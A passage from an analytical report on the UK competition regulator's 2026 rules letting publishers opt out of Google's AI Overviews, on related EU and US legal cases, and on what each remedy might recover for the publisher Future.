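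The Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the British competition regulator, designated Google as having "strategic market status" in general search on 10 October 2025. The designation allows the CMA to write rules for Google's conduct in search, but it isn't a finding that the company broke the law. On 28 January 2026, the CMA proposed rules on publishers' content (*Consultation*, 2026). It imposed the final version on 3 June (*Publisher Conduct Requirement*, 2026).

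Most of the requirement took effect on 3 December 2026. Google now has to let publishers withhold their articles from its AI answers and from the training of its models. It must not rank their links lower in ordinary results for doing so, in the UK or elsewhere. Publishers in any country can use these rights when Google shows AI answers to users in the UK.

Google has until 3 March 2027 to offer the choice page by page. Publishers wanted this because most sites could withdraw only some of their articles without doing themselves too much harm. Google objected that it would have to crawl pages constantly and that users would find the results inconsistent, but later told the CMA that it could build the control in nine months. The CMA had seen no evidence that the control would require more crawling.

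Publishers also asked for separate switches for AI Overviews and AI Mode. They argued that they might have to stay in AI Overviews, which are prominent on the results page, even if they wanted to leave AI Mode. Google replied that the two increasingly work as one product. The CMA didn't require separate switches, partly because it thought more options would make the controls too complicated.

Some publishers wanted Google to use separate crawlers for search and AI, so that they could block the AI crawler and still allow the search one. Google said this would be expensive and bring consumers no tangible benefit. The CMA thought separate crawlers and better controls would be about equally effective, but considered the controls more proportionate.

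Google must also tell publishers how often their links appear in AI features and how often people click them. According to the CMA's summary of the rules, *The publisher conduct requirement* (2026), Google can combine the figures for AI Overviews and AI Mode. Publishers had wanted separate figures because people use the two features differently. Google argued that separate figures would be volatile and hard to compare over time. Its reports initially showed only appearances, but by early December Google was advising site owners to look for pages with high click-through rates in AI features.

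The CMA's rules require Google to take reasonable steps to credit publishers clearly and accurately and to give readers a clear way to reach the source. Many publishers and trade bodies wanted a stricter standard, such as "prominent" credit. Google argued that it already had good reason to credit its sources, and that the draft rules could force it to display dozens of marginal sources, leaving publishers with fewer clicks. The CMA let Google decide how to design the links.

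The CMA also postponed any decision on payment. DMG Media, which publishes the Daily Mail, and the consumer group Which? had asked it to speed up work on fair terms. The CMA expects the opt-out to help publishers negotiate and has promised further measures "if needed".

### Why few publishers have left

The opt-out strengthens a publisher's position in negotiations only if Google believes the publisher might use it, and by November 2026 few publishers seemed ready to. Chris Dicker runs Candr Media, which owns Trusted Reviews, a competitor of Future's technology sites. *Publishers wait for click data before testing Google’s AI opt-out* (Abu-Fadel, 2026) quotes him as saying, "Everyone is holding off." Publishers wanted to know how many visits the AI features brought them before opting out, and they didn't want to experiment around Black Friday.

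Stuart Forrest, formerly of the magazine publisher Bauer, told Digiday that Google should have to ask publishers to opt in, because it would then have to show them why they should. He also feared that Google would cite low use of the opt-out switch as proof that publishers were content. Digiday's *Google’s AI opt-out leaves publishers with a choice they can’t safely use*, which carried his comments, also reported that publishers funded by advertising had less room to experiment than those with many subscribers. Will Hayter of the CMA thought people were making too much of the difference between opting in and opting out.

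Google may have given publishers another reason to stay in AI Overviews. *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out* (Tobitt, 2026) cites a report that Google threatened to exclude publishers from its pilot AI deals if they opted out. If the report is right, a publisher can't use the opt-out to keep its visits and also be paid by Google, which makes its threat to opt out less credible. A buyer can reasonably refuse to pay for articles it isn't allowed to use, though.

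The academics Spencer Cohen and Todd Davies had predicted that an opt-out would fail. In *Opt-out remedies will not fix AI overviews* (2026), they distinguish Google's power over the publishers that supply its content from its power over where users go. An opt-out deals with the supply of content, but they argue that the main harm to competition comes from Google keeping users on its own pages. The ten guides support their argument, since when one site withdraws, the overview and the lost clicks barely change. Davies was a software engineer at Google until 2022.

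### Brussels and the American courts

The European Commission opened an investigation into Google on 9 December 2025 under the EU's ban on abusing a dominant position. It is examining whether Google uses publishers' articles in AI Overviews and AI Mode without paying publishers appropriately, and whether publishers can refuse only by giving up their place in search. The European Publishers Council, a trade body, filed its own complaint in February 2026.

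By mid-2026 the Commission had not committed to a remedy, according to The Sling, an online publication about competition policy. Such investigations have no legal deadline and can take years. Google's worldwide switch may have weakened part of the case, since publishers can now keep their articles out of AI Overviews and still appear in search. But it doesn't resolve their complaints about payment or about how Google used their articles before the switch existed.

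In the United States, Penske Media, which owns Rolling Stone, sued Google in September 2025. The Sling reported that Penske is seeking damages under antitrust law for practices that it says exclude and exploit publishers. Google has called the claims meritless. The case was still pending in June 2026, according to Digiday. A federal court had already found that Google held an illegal monopoly in search, in a case brought by the government. That finding helps Penske, but Penske still has to show that Google used the monopoly to harm publishers. Any damages would go to Penske, so Future would benefit only if the case also changed Google's conduct or encouraged it to settle with other publishers.

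### What each remedy could do for Future

Any remedy for AI Overviews could restore at most the visits Future lost to them, which were about 21 million a month in its 2025 financial year by the rough estimate given earlier. None of these measures would reverse a fall in Google's rankings or revive the market for phones.

Opting out would recover very little of that. Future's how-to articles and buying guides have too many substitutes, and its exclusive test results probably attract a small share of its readers. It might make sense to hide a few of those results with data-nosnippet or, from March 2027, to withdraw individual reviews.

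Clearer links inside AI Overviews could bring back some visits, but in the experiment the links inside overviews supplied only about 0.03 clicks per search, while the overviews removed 0.23. Doubling the clicks on those links would restore about an eighth of the loss. Restoring all of it would require more than eight times as many clicks, and Google's 2026 changes to its links are unlikely to have produced anywhere near that many.

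Future could use the data to learn how many visits it would lose by opting out of AI Overviews, but not how many it would have if the overviews didn't exist. Even an experiment with the opt-out switch can't measure that, because the overview stays on the page after a publisher opts out.

Payment is the only one of the four that could replace a large part of the lost income, though it wouldn't bring readers back. AI Overviews may have cost Future up to £8 million of profit in the six months to March 2026, so Google would have to pay up to about £16 million a year to cover losses at that rate. Google is unlikely to offer that much voluntarily for articles it can mostly replace. Cohen and Davies told the CMA that European copyright law had already given publishers a right to refuse or charge for the use of their work, but that Google's stronger bargaining position had undermined that right.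 Their response called for mandatory licensing instead.

The case for paying publishers is stronger than it was in the earlier European dispute over news links. The International Center for Law & Economics, an American research group, argues in a white paper that evidence of harm to publishers was lacking then, whereas early studies of AI Overviews show a measurable loss of traffic. But payment wouldn't necessarily save jobs, since Future could spend the money on debt or acquisitions.

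A rule that kept the summaries away from the top of the page might restore more visits than any of these measures, because summaries in that position caused nearly all the lost visits in the experiment. The British requirement doesn't include such a rule. Google could object that many users want the answer first, and Cohen and Davies accept that AI Overviews can reasonably count as a product improvement, but argue that this doesn't settle whether the summaries are lawful.

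Future's position on opting out is unclear. The CMA names DMG Media, the Financial Times and Guardian Media Group among the publishers that commented on its proposals for controls, data and links. It doesn't name Future, but some respondents were anonymous. In the statements to staff and investors described earlier, Future's managers talked about finding readers outside Google and didn't mention opting out. Future also has a commercial reason to stay in, because if it withdrew its sites, Google's AI answers could no longer cite the articles it produces for Future Optic clients, who pay to be mentioned in those answers.
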